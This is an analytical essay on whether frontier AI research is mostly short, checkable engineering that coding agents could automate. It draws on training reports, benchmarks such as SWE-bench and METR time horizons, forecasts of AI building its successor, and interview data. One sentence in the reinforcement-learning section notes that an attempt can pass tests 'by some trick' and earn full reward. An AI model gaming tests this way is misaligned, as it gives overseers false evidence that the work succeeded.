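# The case that frontier AI research is mostly short, checkable engineering tasks

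## How frontier models are built and how AI agents are tested on that work

Some staff at AI companies and some forecasters think that frontier AI research is mostly short engineering tasks with quick results, and that AI systems good at coding can therefore take over much of it. Whether they are right depends on what people do when they build a frontier model, and on how closely tests of AI coding skill resemble that work.

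A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, and training one is expensive. Its core is a language model, a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The network has billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training feeds it trillions of tokens in batches and adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the prediction error, called the loss. The computation runs on hundreds or thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) at once, and developers measure it in GPU-hours.

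*When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work of building frontier models into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training; research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them and choosing what to try next. An engineering task in this sense has a goal that someone has already set, so running a specified experiment counts as one. Research requires judgment, usually called research taste, about which problems and ideas are worth pursuing and which results to trust.

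### The stages of development

The leading companies publish little about how they train their models. Teams that work in the open give fuller accounts. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, covers SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models with up to 375 billion parameters. *No Second Run* (2026), from SII and Xinxu AI, describes a 30-billion-parameter model. None of these models was the strongest of its time. The reports are a good guide to the kinds of work involved, but a weaker guide to how much of each kind a leading company does.

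Data preparation comes first. SII and Xinxu AI ran raw web pages, documents and code through six pipelines with more than 30 processing stages to produce 1,053 data subsets. A typical small task is decontamination, which means deleting training documents that contain questions from tests that will be used to evaluate the model. The K2 Team's program searched for shared runs of eight tokens, extended each match and scored the overlap. The team removed 88,625 documents on that basis. Deciding whether to train a model on unverified data, however, takes judgment. The K2 Team left much of its generated data unverified because it believed that flawed examples could still teach a model to plan or recover from errors.

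Small trial runs follow, most of them ablations, which add, remove or change one component to measure its effect. Hugging Face, for example, tried mixing two large collections of English web text in five proportions, from 20/80 to 80/20. Setting up such a series is routine, but judging how far to trust the results is harder, as the K2 Team's choice between three data mixes shows. In trial models of 1.5 billion parameters, a mix rich in instruction-style examples had the best average over 13 benchmarks, 40.5, and a mix rich in web text had the worst, 36.6. The team then fitted curves to a grid of small runs and extrapolated to 31.2 billion parameters, where the order reversed, with predicted scores of 57.4 for the web-heavy mix and 55.1 for the instruction-heavy mix. The team trusted this prediction and chose the web-heavy mix, although the extrapolation was to about 20 times the largest model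 size in the fit and 340 times the largest amount of data.

Pretraining, in which the model learns from the bulk of its text, uses more computing power than any other training stage. According to *No Second Run*, a full pretraining run lasts months and uses hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, so few projects can pay for a second. Writing a script to monitor the loss is a typical small task at this stage. The K2 Team's monitor read the latest losses every 30 minutes. If ten steps in a row were above 0.97 and the highest was above 1.2, it restarted the run from a copy saved before the trouble. How far back to go can be a matter of judgment. Near step 199,555, the largest model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Restarting from step 199,500 repeatedly led to the same spike. Restarting from step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. The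 team deliberately gave the monitor no rule for such cases so that an engineer would look at them.

After pretraining, the K2 Team trained the model on nearly 2 trillion more tokens of more carefully chosen data, with longer documents. It then moved to post-training, which turns a predictor of text into a model that carries out tasks. The team used reinforcement learning (explained below) to train five versions of the largest model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions, and merged them by combining their parameters. Tests of the merged model revealed gaps, such as trouble with unfamiliar tool formats. Supplying demonstrations to fix such a gap is a small task, but choosing which five domains to train for depends on what the model is for.

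Developers also evaluate models throughout this work. Hugging Face advises teams to confirm, before any training, that their own test programs reproduce the scores other developers have published, which is tedious but quite well defined. It is less clear what a score means for the finished model. SII and Xinxu AI saw the average score of their raw model stay near 61 between steps 123,000 and 210,000. Although this looked like a reason to stop or change the recipe, later copies of the model did better after further training. When they briefly trained six saved copies from that stretch on worked examples, scores rose from 65.34 to 66.83. They trained each copy only once, so the small differences between neighbouring copies mean little, but the overall rise is more believable.

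Every stage depends on infrastructure, the software that spreads a model over many GPUs, feeds it data and saves its state. About 1 trillion tokens into a planned 11 trillion, Hugging Face noticed that SmolLM3 was doing worse than a smaller predecessor had done at the same point, although its loss curve looked fine. The team had tested nearly everything else, so it suspected the code that splits the model across two GPUs. It confirmed this by training a smaller model with and without the split. Both GPUs had started from the same random seed, and the team fixed the problem by adding a different number to the seed on each GPU. It then restarted training, discarding the work on the first trillion tokens, rather than continue with a damaged model. Feedback time, the time it takes to learn whether a step worked, ran to days in this case, although the mistake took only moments to correct.

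### The research loop

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, eight researchers described the work to Owen (2024) in much the same way, as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Dividing the experiment into implementation and run is useful because implementation takes a person's time, while the run mostly takes computing time.

Hugging Face followed this loop when it decided how much code to include in SmolLM3's training data. The hypothesis came from published work that recommended 25%, on the grounds that code also improves a model's general reasoning. To test it, the team changed a few proportions in a configuration file and ran trial models. With 25% code, scores on English benchmarks fell markedly, and with 10% they were no better than with none. The team could have dropped code on those results alone, but it kept 10% because it wanted a model that could program.

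Trial runs are small because a team needs many of them. Hugging Face's standard ablation trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens, which took eight GPUs about a day and a half, or roughly 290 GPU-hours. The main run used 276,480 GPU-hours, nearly a thousand times as much. More than 100 ablations, together with debugging, used another 161,280. Experiments take most of the computing budget at AI companies generally, according to the research group Epoch AI.

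A result from a small run may not hold at full size. Hugging Face's rule of thumb is that a team can safely discard whatever hurts a small model, but whatever helps one needs a longer test. The K2 Team's choice of data mix conflicts with the first half of that rule, because the mix it adopted had come last in the small runs. That choice was also based on a prediction, so the two methods disagree, but the rule isn't refuted. *No Second Run* adds that when a question involves the architecture, the data and the infrastructure together, a trial that could settle it costs about as much as the full run. SII and Xinxu AI therefore used their two pilot runs, which they stopped at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, to find faults and did not extrapolate scores from them.

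### Reinforcement learning with checked rewards

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, including code. Reinforcement learning teaches it from the outcomes of its own attempts. For coding, the developer gives the model a task and a repository (the files of a software project) in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The model makes several attempts. A program called a verifier tests each result and assigns a reward, for example 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The training procedure then changes the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely.

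One common method, which does not need a person to mark the answers, compares the reward for each attempt with the average for its group. Suppose a model tries a task eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, and the update makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need a large supply of tasks that the current model solves sometimes but not always.

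Reinforcement learning suits programming very well because both the model and an outside judge can easily check the result. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes generating checkable programming tasks on a large scale, each with an environment in which the code can run. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the KwaiKAT team at the Chinese company Kuaishou, reports more than 100,000 training samples. The method's weakness is that the reward depends only on the tests, so an attempt that passes them by some trick gets the same reward as an honest solution.

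### SWE-bench

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the best-known one for software engineering, *SWE-bench*, from the history of 12 popular Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue (usually a bug or a feature request) and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change, and kept only those where at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

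The model receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the repair. It must produce a patch, a file listing the lines to change, without seeing the original repair or the tests that came with it. The scoring program applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the repair, plus others (51 in the median case) that check whether existing features still work. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks resolved. An average repository has 438,000 lines of code and an average original repair touched about 33 of them, so much of the difficulty is finding where to make the change. SWE-bench Verified, a later subset, keeps tasks with a clear description and a fair automatic check.

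Fixing Hugging Face's seed bug would make a reasonable and easy SWE-bench task once someone had written down that the two GPUs shared a seed. But for the first trillion tokens of training, the team had no such issue to give a model. They knew only that the score was somewhat lower than they had expected.

The method used to build the benchmark also produces training tasks. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) extended the benchmark to seven programming languages, with 1,632 tasks for testing, and released another 4,723 for reinforcement learning. Models are thus trained on tasks very similar to those they are later tested on, which affects whether their scores predict anything about research.

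### Agents and time horizons

Resolving an issue usually takes many steps, and it is attempted by agents, which are language models that run code and take many steps on their own towards a goal. Each agent needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and may coordinate several copies of it. In a simple scaffold, the model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it and returns the output. The model then uses the output to write its next command, and this repeats until it submits an answer or reaches a limit. A test result therefore measures the model and scaffold together.

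Percentages on different benchmarks are hard to compare. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed human working time as a common unit. Their first set of 170 tasks includes repairing the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes a skilled person about nine minutes, writing a script that converts data from one format to another, which takes 56 minutes, and making a trading simulator 30 times faster, which takes eight hours.

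Seven of the eight-hour tasks come from *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, and are the closest to the work of building models. One is to write a faster kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU, and another is to run a scaling-law experiment, which uses small models to predict how large ones will behave. Human experts and agents get the same machine, the same starting solution and a way to score their progress. Wijk and colleagues note that real research engineering is larger in scope, with vaguer goals and slower feedback.

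To compute a time horizon, METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. Next the agent attempts each task several times, and METR records success or failure. Finally METR fits a curve for the probability of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the working time a skilled human needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, measured in the same units as t. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

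Take an invented agent that makes 30 attempts at each of four task lengths:

| Human time for the task | Successes in 30 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 24 | 80% |
| 40 minutes | 20 | 67% |
| 160 minutes | 10 | 33% |
| 320 minutes | 6 | 20% |

The curve that fits these results has β = 1 and h = 80 minutes, so the agent's 50% time horizon is 80 minutes, although none of the tasks is that long. Its 80% horizon is 20 minutes. This gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this is untrue between about 2 and 30 minutes.

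An 80-minute horizon refers to tasks that take people 80 minutes. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The agent's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who know the field but have never seen the project, so METR compares an 80-minute task with 80 minutes of work by a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who had worked on the same code for a year might need far less time.

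## The argument step by step, and who makes it

People who expect coding agents to take over much of frontier research usually argue from examples and trends, and leave some of the steps unstated. Written out in full, the strongest version of their argument goes like this:

1. People who build frontier models spend most of their working hours on engineering tasks.
2. Most of that engineering divides into short tasks, which would take a skilled person anywhere from a few minutes to a few days.
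3. Most of those short tasks are checkable, meaning that the worker and an outside judge can both test the result easily and cheaply.
4. Small steps of this kind produce most of the progress in frontier AI.
5. AI agents can do these tasks.
6. Skill at coding therefore carries over to much of AI research.

The last line is a claim about transfer, the degree to which skill on one kind of task predicts or produces skill on another.

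Agents should improve fastest at checkable tasks, because these suit reinforcement learning. Checkable results also save people's time, because a researcher who has to redo an agent's analysis before believing it gains little by delegating it.

The claim about hours can be true even if the claim about progress is false. Suppose a team spends 95 hours implementing and running experiments for every five hours it spends choosing them. If a better choice in those five hours would have doubled the value of the results, a good deal of the team's progress depends on research taste, even though nearly all of its labour is engineering.

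### Two conclusions

The modest conclusion is that AI speeds up research while people still direct it. This follows if engineering takes most of the hours, if it divides into short tasks, and if agents can do those tasks without creating too much checking for people. It doesn't require small steps to produce most of the progress. Even if all progress came from rare ideas, researchers who no longer had to write code could test more of their ideas. But the conclusion also depends on an unlisted premise, that people's time limits the pace of research, since a team whose GPUs are always busy gains less from faster coding.

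The strong conclusion, that AI builds its own successor without people, requires more than showing that most research is engineering. If engineering takes 80% of the hours and agents do all of it instantly, people still have to do the other 20%, so research goes at most five times faster. To do without people, AI has to take over that 20% as well or make progress without it. The strong conclusion therefore depends on a more demanding version of the claim about small steps, in which small steps are sufficient by themselves and AI can choose which ones to take.

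### Clark and the Anthropic Institute

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the fullest statement of the argument in May 2026 in *Automating AI Research*, issue 455 of the newsletter Import AI. He estimated about a 60% chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance for 2027. He expected a demonstration with a smaller model within a year or two, but thought frontier models would be harder because they cost far more and depend on the hard work of many people.

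Most of the essay is about what agents can do, and its evidence is a long series of rising benchmark scores. Clark says that much of what AI researchers do, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, would take a person a few hours. That is well within the 50% time horizon of about 12 hours that he cites for Claude Opus 4.6. But he gives no count of researchers' hours.

Clark describes progress as a cycle in which researchers take a system that performs well, scale up some aspect of it, such as data or computing power, see what breaks, engineer a fix and scale up again. He calls most of this "meat and potatoes" engineering. Much other research, he says, consists of rerunning existing experiments with different parameters. Good intuition helps in choosing the parameters, but AI can choose them too, as early programs that searched automatically for network designs did. New ideas on the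 scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come along only occasionally.

Clark then quotes Thomas Edison's saying that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. This supports the claim about hours much better than the claim about progress, because Edison's ratio describes where the effort goes. Whether the 99% was worth doing could still depend on the 1%.

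Clark is less sure about research than about engineering. He finds the case convincing that AI can already automate "vast swatches, perhaps the entirety" of AI engineering, but writes that it is "not yet clear how much of AI research it can automate", since some parts of research may require different skills. He also thinks it a safe bet that even uncreative systems can push themselves forward, though more slowly than creative ones. Yet his reason for not expecting full automation in 2027 is that research needs some creativity, which as of May 2026 he had not seen from AI in any major way. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because if uncreative systems could build their successors, a lack of creativity would slow later progress but would not delay full automation. He is probably confident about the engineering but unsure whether small steps are enough, and the 60% reflects both.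 He says that if full automation has not arrived by the end of 2028, the current approach to AI has some fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

*When AI builds itself* (June 2026) includes the same cycle and line from Edison, but it isn't independent support, because Clark wrote it with Marina Favaro for the Anthropic Institute, an arm of the company. Favaro and Clark also respond to an objection. People at Anthropic still choose which problems to work on, and a critic might say that this choice matters most. Favaro and Clark reply that "eureka!" moments rarely advance AI. They argue that ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most of the progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. They say Claude now does this kind of work very well.

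They also say that large-scale progress is "mostly a function of tools and resources", because these determine how many experiments a company can run and how soon it gets results. That may be right, but it weakens the case for automation as well as supporting it. If progress depends on the number of experiments, computing power may limit it more than labour does, in which case faster coding would help less.

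Favaro and Clark also argue that progress would accelerate, and keep compounding, even if Claude never acquired good research taste. They estimate, without giving a source, that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5%, a person who did nothing else could direct up to 20 times as much work as before, provided the twentieth project was as worthwhile as the first. But this gain would happen only once, so for the acceleration to compound, the share of work left to people would have to keep shrinking, or better models would have to speed up that work too.

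They also suggest that taste may be one more ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. Some evidence comes from a test using 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is real progress on hard cases, but the models were being compared with choices already known to be poor. The test also covered only the next step in an investigation, which is a much smaller decision than choosing what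 to investigate.

Favaro and Clark still think the most likely future is the modest one, in which AI does much of the development while people set directions and judge results. They treat full self-improvement as plausible if the trends continue, but call it "not inevitable".

Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher, takes a similar position. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports his view that models will take over the work of junior research scientists, but not research taste or the ability to form a coherent long-term agenda. He also thinks that software engineering as a whole demands more skill at its highest level than AI research, narrowly defined. If so, an agent that mastered all of software engineering would have few technical difficulties left in AI research and would mainly lack judgment.

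Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding agents and raise money on the expectation of rapid progress. Their staff therefore stand to gain if people believe the argument, but they also see work that outsiders cannot.

### Earlier forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), after he left OpenAI and before the agents it now relies on existed. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he called the job of an AI researcher "fairly straightforward, in the grand scheme of things": read the literature, think of new questions, implement experiments to test them, interpret the results and repeat. As evidence, he listed breakthroughs that amount to very little code. One is normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. Another is the residual connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output (f(x)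 + x instead of f(x)). A third corrected a mistake in earlier work on how large a model should be for a given amount of computing power.

These examples show that a breakthrough can be easy to implement. Anyone could have typed "+ x", but it was hard to know that it was worth typing. An article in Lawfare similarly objected that even the tasks Aschenbrenner calls straightforward require reasoning in novel situations. But Aschenbrenner's case does not really depend on coding skill carrying over to the rest of research. He expected AI to match or surpass the best researchers at the whole job, partly because it could read every paper and learn from every experiment a company had ever run.

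He also expected the last part of the job to hold things up. If AI automates 70% of the work, he wrote, the other 30% soon becomes the bottleneck, and the final 10% might be especially hard. Allowing for this, his forecast had three stages:

| Period | What AI can do | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | Most of an engineer's job, with blind spots elsewhere | 1.5 to 2 times as fast |
| 2027/28 | More than 90% of a researcher's job | At least 3 times as fast |
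| 2028/29 | The whole job | At least 10 times as fast |

Aschenbrenner imagined a million-fold increase in research labour but settled on a figure of only ten, because he thought computing power for experiments would be the main constraint. He credits the best counterargument to a friend, James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people at the leading companies produce most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury thought this was because the academics lack computing power, in which case adding researchers would not help much. Aschenbrenner replied that most academics had been working on the wrong problems and did not know what the companies knew. Both explanations fit the facts he gives, so the example doesn't show how much extra labour would help.

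*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, separates coding from the rest of research more carefully. It divides research into implementing experiments and selecting them, which includes interpreting the results. It predicted that AI would automate implementation first, because code is easier to evaluate and there is more data to train on. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define a "superhuman coder" as an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best coder. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing budget. The definition leaves out having ideas and setting priorities.

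How much would such a system speed up research? Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that coding would go about 100 times as fast, and then estimated what a company could gain from that:

| Effect of very fast coding | Estimated multiplier |
|---|---|
| Concentrating computing power on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less computing power on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 |
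| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that identical agents share | 0.8 to 1 |

Multiplying these together gives about 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10, which the forecast rounds down to 5. This figure is for progress in algorithms, with computing power held fixed. Kokotajlo and Lifland call it a guess. The breakdown is more informative than the total because it shows that almost all of the gain comes from getting more out of each GPU. Once writing code takes almost no time, the remaining work is waiting for experiments and deciding which to run.

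The scenario reaches the strong conclusion only once its AI systems have research taste. The same forecast estimates that a system as good as the best human researcher at everything, including selection, would speed up progress by a factor of 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be such a researcher, and a 30% chance that closing the gap would be a scientific problem needing new methods, perhaps because research is harder to score than code. AI 2027 is also inconsistent about how much taste the first superhuman coder would have. Its *Timelines Forecast* gives two forecasters' estimate that the coder would have at least the taste of a median researcher at a frontier company, whereas its *Takeoff Forecast* assumes the 25th percentile.

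Eli Lifland has since revised the model and kept this division. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview from August, he said that unlimited coding labour might speed up software research about 15 times before the fixed supply of computing power and taste limited further gains. A very fast acceleration would probably come mostly from better taste, since choosing experiments twice as well is like having twice the computing power. He also said the original forecast wrongly assumed that if AI doubles the speed of research, software keeps improving twice as fast. In fact, improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

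Both forecasts require AI to gain skills besides coding before it can build itself. Aschenbrenner assumes it will gain them at nearly the same time as coding, and *AI 2027* treats research taste as a separate ability that AI must also develop.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's target falls between the two conclusions. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he believed the company would have an automated research intern by September 2026. In July 2026 Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. On 6 September the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the goal. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

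OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI probably met its goal by that definition, but the definition covers only work whose aim someone has already set. The announcement relies on records of how researchers used agents, which an AI classifier sorted into successes and failures, and includes no separate test that an intern has to pass. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI could also count only tasks whose outcome it could establish, so the sample leans towards checkable work, where agents should do best.

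The same document is also relevant to the other premises. It describes much of AI research as labour-intensive work to get an improvement into one of the company's main models. Researchers design the improvement, write evaluations, build infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and add whatever works to the main training run. This sounds a lot like Clark's cycle, but the document also says that a failure at any of these steps can hold up the whole process, and that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. High-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the text that agents produce, but that share is a poor measure of how much planning matters, because a decision to drop a project takes one line and a program takes thousands. OpenAI states more directly that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

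OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects another constraint, unrelated to coding or taste. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that he thinks companies' confidence in their monitoring will increasingly limit progress, because they cannot responsibly scale up systems whose behaviour they can't follow.

### Rival views of where automation leads

People who accept that agents do more of the work every year still disagree about what follows. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a day-and-a-half workshop for researchers, forecasters and policy experts from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Builds AI* that participants often talked past one another because they pictured automation proceeding in different ways. Their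 disagreement is still current, though the workshop's account of what AI could do is out of date because the workshop took place more than a year before OpenAI's announcement.

In the first picture, an explosion, AI does a growing share of research, and the productivity gain rises from perhaps 20% to 10-fold, 100-fold and then 1,000-fold. Faster progress soon removes any remaining bottlenecks. Anyone who holds this view accepts all six steps above and adds that AI will also learn the rest of the job.

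A person can accept nearly all of that and still expect a fizzle, in which AI automates more and more of the research but each round of work improves capabilities too little to drive the next. On this view, the mistake is to assume that small steps will keep improving capabilities as much as they have in the past.

Others expect Amdahl's law to apply. Under this rule from computing, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. For example, AI might write the code and run the experiments while people still have to think up new research programmes, which would limit the pace of research. This view is compatible with the modest conclusion but rules out the strong one for as long as AI can't do the remaining tasks.

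Toner and colleagues call the fourth picture the expanding pie. As AI takes over existing tasks, researchers find that further progress requires new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Research may go very fast, but people stay central to it. Of the four pictures, this is the hardest to reconcile with the argument, because a survey of working hours covers only the tasks that exist now. Even if agents could do all of those tasks, research might involve different ones next year.

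More data may not settle the matter, because each side can explain away what the other takes as proof. At the time of the workshop, models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. People expecting slow progress saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people expecting fast progress saw it as a fault in the software tools that someone would soon fix. When agents automate more tasks, those expecting fast progress see a trend towards full automation. Those expecting slow progress can answer that agents are automating the tasks that are easiest to describe and assess, and that the trend will stop when those run out. This answer uses checkability, one of the argument's own premises, as a reason to expect a limit.

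Toner and colleagues suggest what evidence to look for. They rank research tasks in four levels, from bottom to top: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, having ideas, and strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they warn that data about those levels may not appear until shortly before full automation. In the meantime, the time AI takes to get from one level to the next gives some indication of when it will reach the top. A company could also record what its researchers do after agents take over a task. If the researchers keep having to take on new work that is hard to automate, that would be evidence for the expanding pie.

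## Where researchers' working hours go

The argument starts with the claim that people who build frontier models spend most of their working hours on engineering. No frontier AI company appears to have published timesheets, which could settle the question, so the available evidence consists of interviews, logs of training runs and records of the work that staff hand to AI agents.

### Epoch AI's interviews

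*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports on eight one-hour interviews with AI researchers and engineers, which are still the most direct evidence of how they divide their time. Owen asked open questions, starting by asking about a typical day, and looked for recurring themes. Six of the eight interviewees stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, but by their descriptions these take little time of their own. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. One expected to need about five rounds of debugging to get a fairly complex training method working.

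Seven participants also mentioned studying other people's work, and six mentioned communicating with colleagues. Only two described launching and monitoring experiments as a separate task, one of whom kept a big spreadsheet of when each run was due. People who worked on small experiments barely mentioned launching or monitoring them, so the mix of tasks probably depends a good deal on the scale of the project.

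Owen's two accounts differ on how much engineering senior people do. In the shorter summary, Owen describes engineering as a core part of everyone's work, even for those who had taken on more planning and management. In the full report, Owen describes it as core in most cases and says senior participants spent less time on it as they moved towards managing others. The full report is more specific and probably more reliable. Engineering could therefore take up most of a team's hours even if the people who decide what the team works on do little of it.

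Only four of the eight researchers interviewed had worked on large language models at frontier companies or on leading open-source models, and one of those four evaluated finished models rather than training them. Owen found participants through publications, existing contacts and referrals rather than at random. Even if eight randomly chosen researchers all agreed, the true share who agree could be as low as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The interviews are good evidence that engineering takes up much of a hands-on researcher's time, but they can't be used to estimate what percentage it takes up at frontier companies.

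### Two sample tasks

Owen then showed participants two tasks from tests of AI agents that were under development, and asked how much of their time they would save if AI could do similar work.

One task concerned attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token in a text to the others. Sparse attention saves computing power by relating each token to only some of the others. The agent receives a trained model with its code, swaps in sparse attention, trains the model a little further and measures the result. One participant, who had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention, said that an AI able to do this would automate 60% of their time. Another put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project". Five participants broadly took the optimistic side and three the pessimistic side.

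Two days in a three-month project is about 3% of the working time, so the two estimates differ by a factor of about 20. People's jobs differ, but the gap probably also comes from how they interpreted the question. One person may have pictured every well-specified experiment, and another only this one.

The other task was to fix a concurrency error in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs. A CUDA program can put operations into several queues, called streams, that run at the same time. An error can occur if one stream reads memory before another has finished writing to it. Six participants thought an AI able to fix such bugs would speed up research meaningfully, but most were reluctant to say by how much. One said debugging takes about 70% of coding time if it includes everything after the code first fails. This isn't comparable with the 60% above because it is a share of coding time,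 so someone who codes for half the week would spend 35% of the week debugging.

The participant who gave the low estimate for sparse attention said that code that raises no error is much harder to debug, and that help with it would be "infinitely more useful". An error message usually gives the line where the program stopped, and its disappearance is some reason to think the fix worked. When a program finishes but produces wrong numbers, the programmer has neither clue. The fault may be in the data, the code or the hardware, or the idea itself may be bad. The shared random seed in SmolLM3 was a bug of this kind. Time spent looking for such a bug counts as engineering, although much of it goes into forming hypotheses and choosing experiments to test them.

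### The OPT-175B logbook

Engineers write a log as things happen, so it relies less on memory than interviews do. In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and the log of its training. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) says the notes disclose the "human overhead required" when training becomes unstable. The log is now a historical document, but few others are as detailed. *OPT-175B*, a page of notes about the run, describes 114 pages of log entries written by on-call engineers over 63 calendar days, and estimates that training was running 52% to 59% of the time.

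Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts during training. Each time, the team paused the run, tested for faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. When the loss shot up, the team went back to an earlier copy and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. It also tried a simpler training algorithm partway through, but switched back when progress stalled.

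Nearly all of this is engineering, but a log of the main training run was likely to show mostly engineering. The team had settled the design beforehand and copied most of it from OpenAI's GPT-3 to reduce the risk of instability, so it had fewer research decisions to make than a team trying something new. The published summary also counts events rather than hours, so 35 restarts could mean 35 hours of work or 350.

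Better software has since removed much of this labour. The training run for Llama 3 405B, a later Meta model, used 16,000 GPUs and had 419 failures in 54 days, according to slides from a June talk by sam.onl (2026). Automation handled 99% of the recoveries, leaving about four for people.

### What AI companies have recorded since 2024

Two of Owen's participants predicted that within five years agents would implement and run experiments from a plain-language description. Two years later, OpenAI's research intern does roughly this. The newer data therefore comes from companies where agents already do part of the engineering, and it mostly covers the agents' work.

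For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts from its coding agent. Of those surveyed, 55% used Claude every day for debugging, 42% for understanding code and 37% for building new features. They tended to give Claude work that was well defined, dull, low-stakes or easy to verify, and to keep high-level thinking and design decisions that needed taste. Building new features made up 54.6% of the agent's use by the team that pretrains Claude, and much of that was running extra experiments.

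This division of work resembles the one in Owen's interviews, but daily use does not measure hours. Staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, offered bands of 20 percentage points for such estimates, so the lowest band includes both people who could delegate nothing and people who could delegate almost a fifth of their job. The answers were not anonymous, and about half came from people who responded to a general post and may have been keener on Claude than their colleagues. The limits of delegation were also changing, with code design and planning rising from 1% to 9.9% of the agent's use between February and August 2025.

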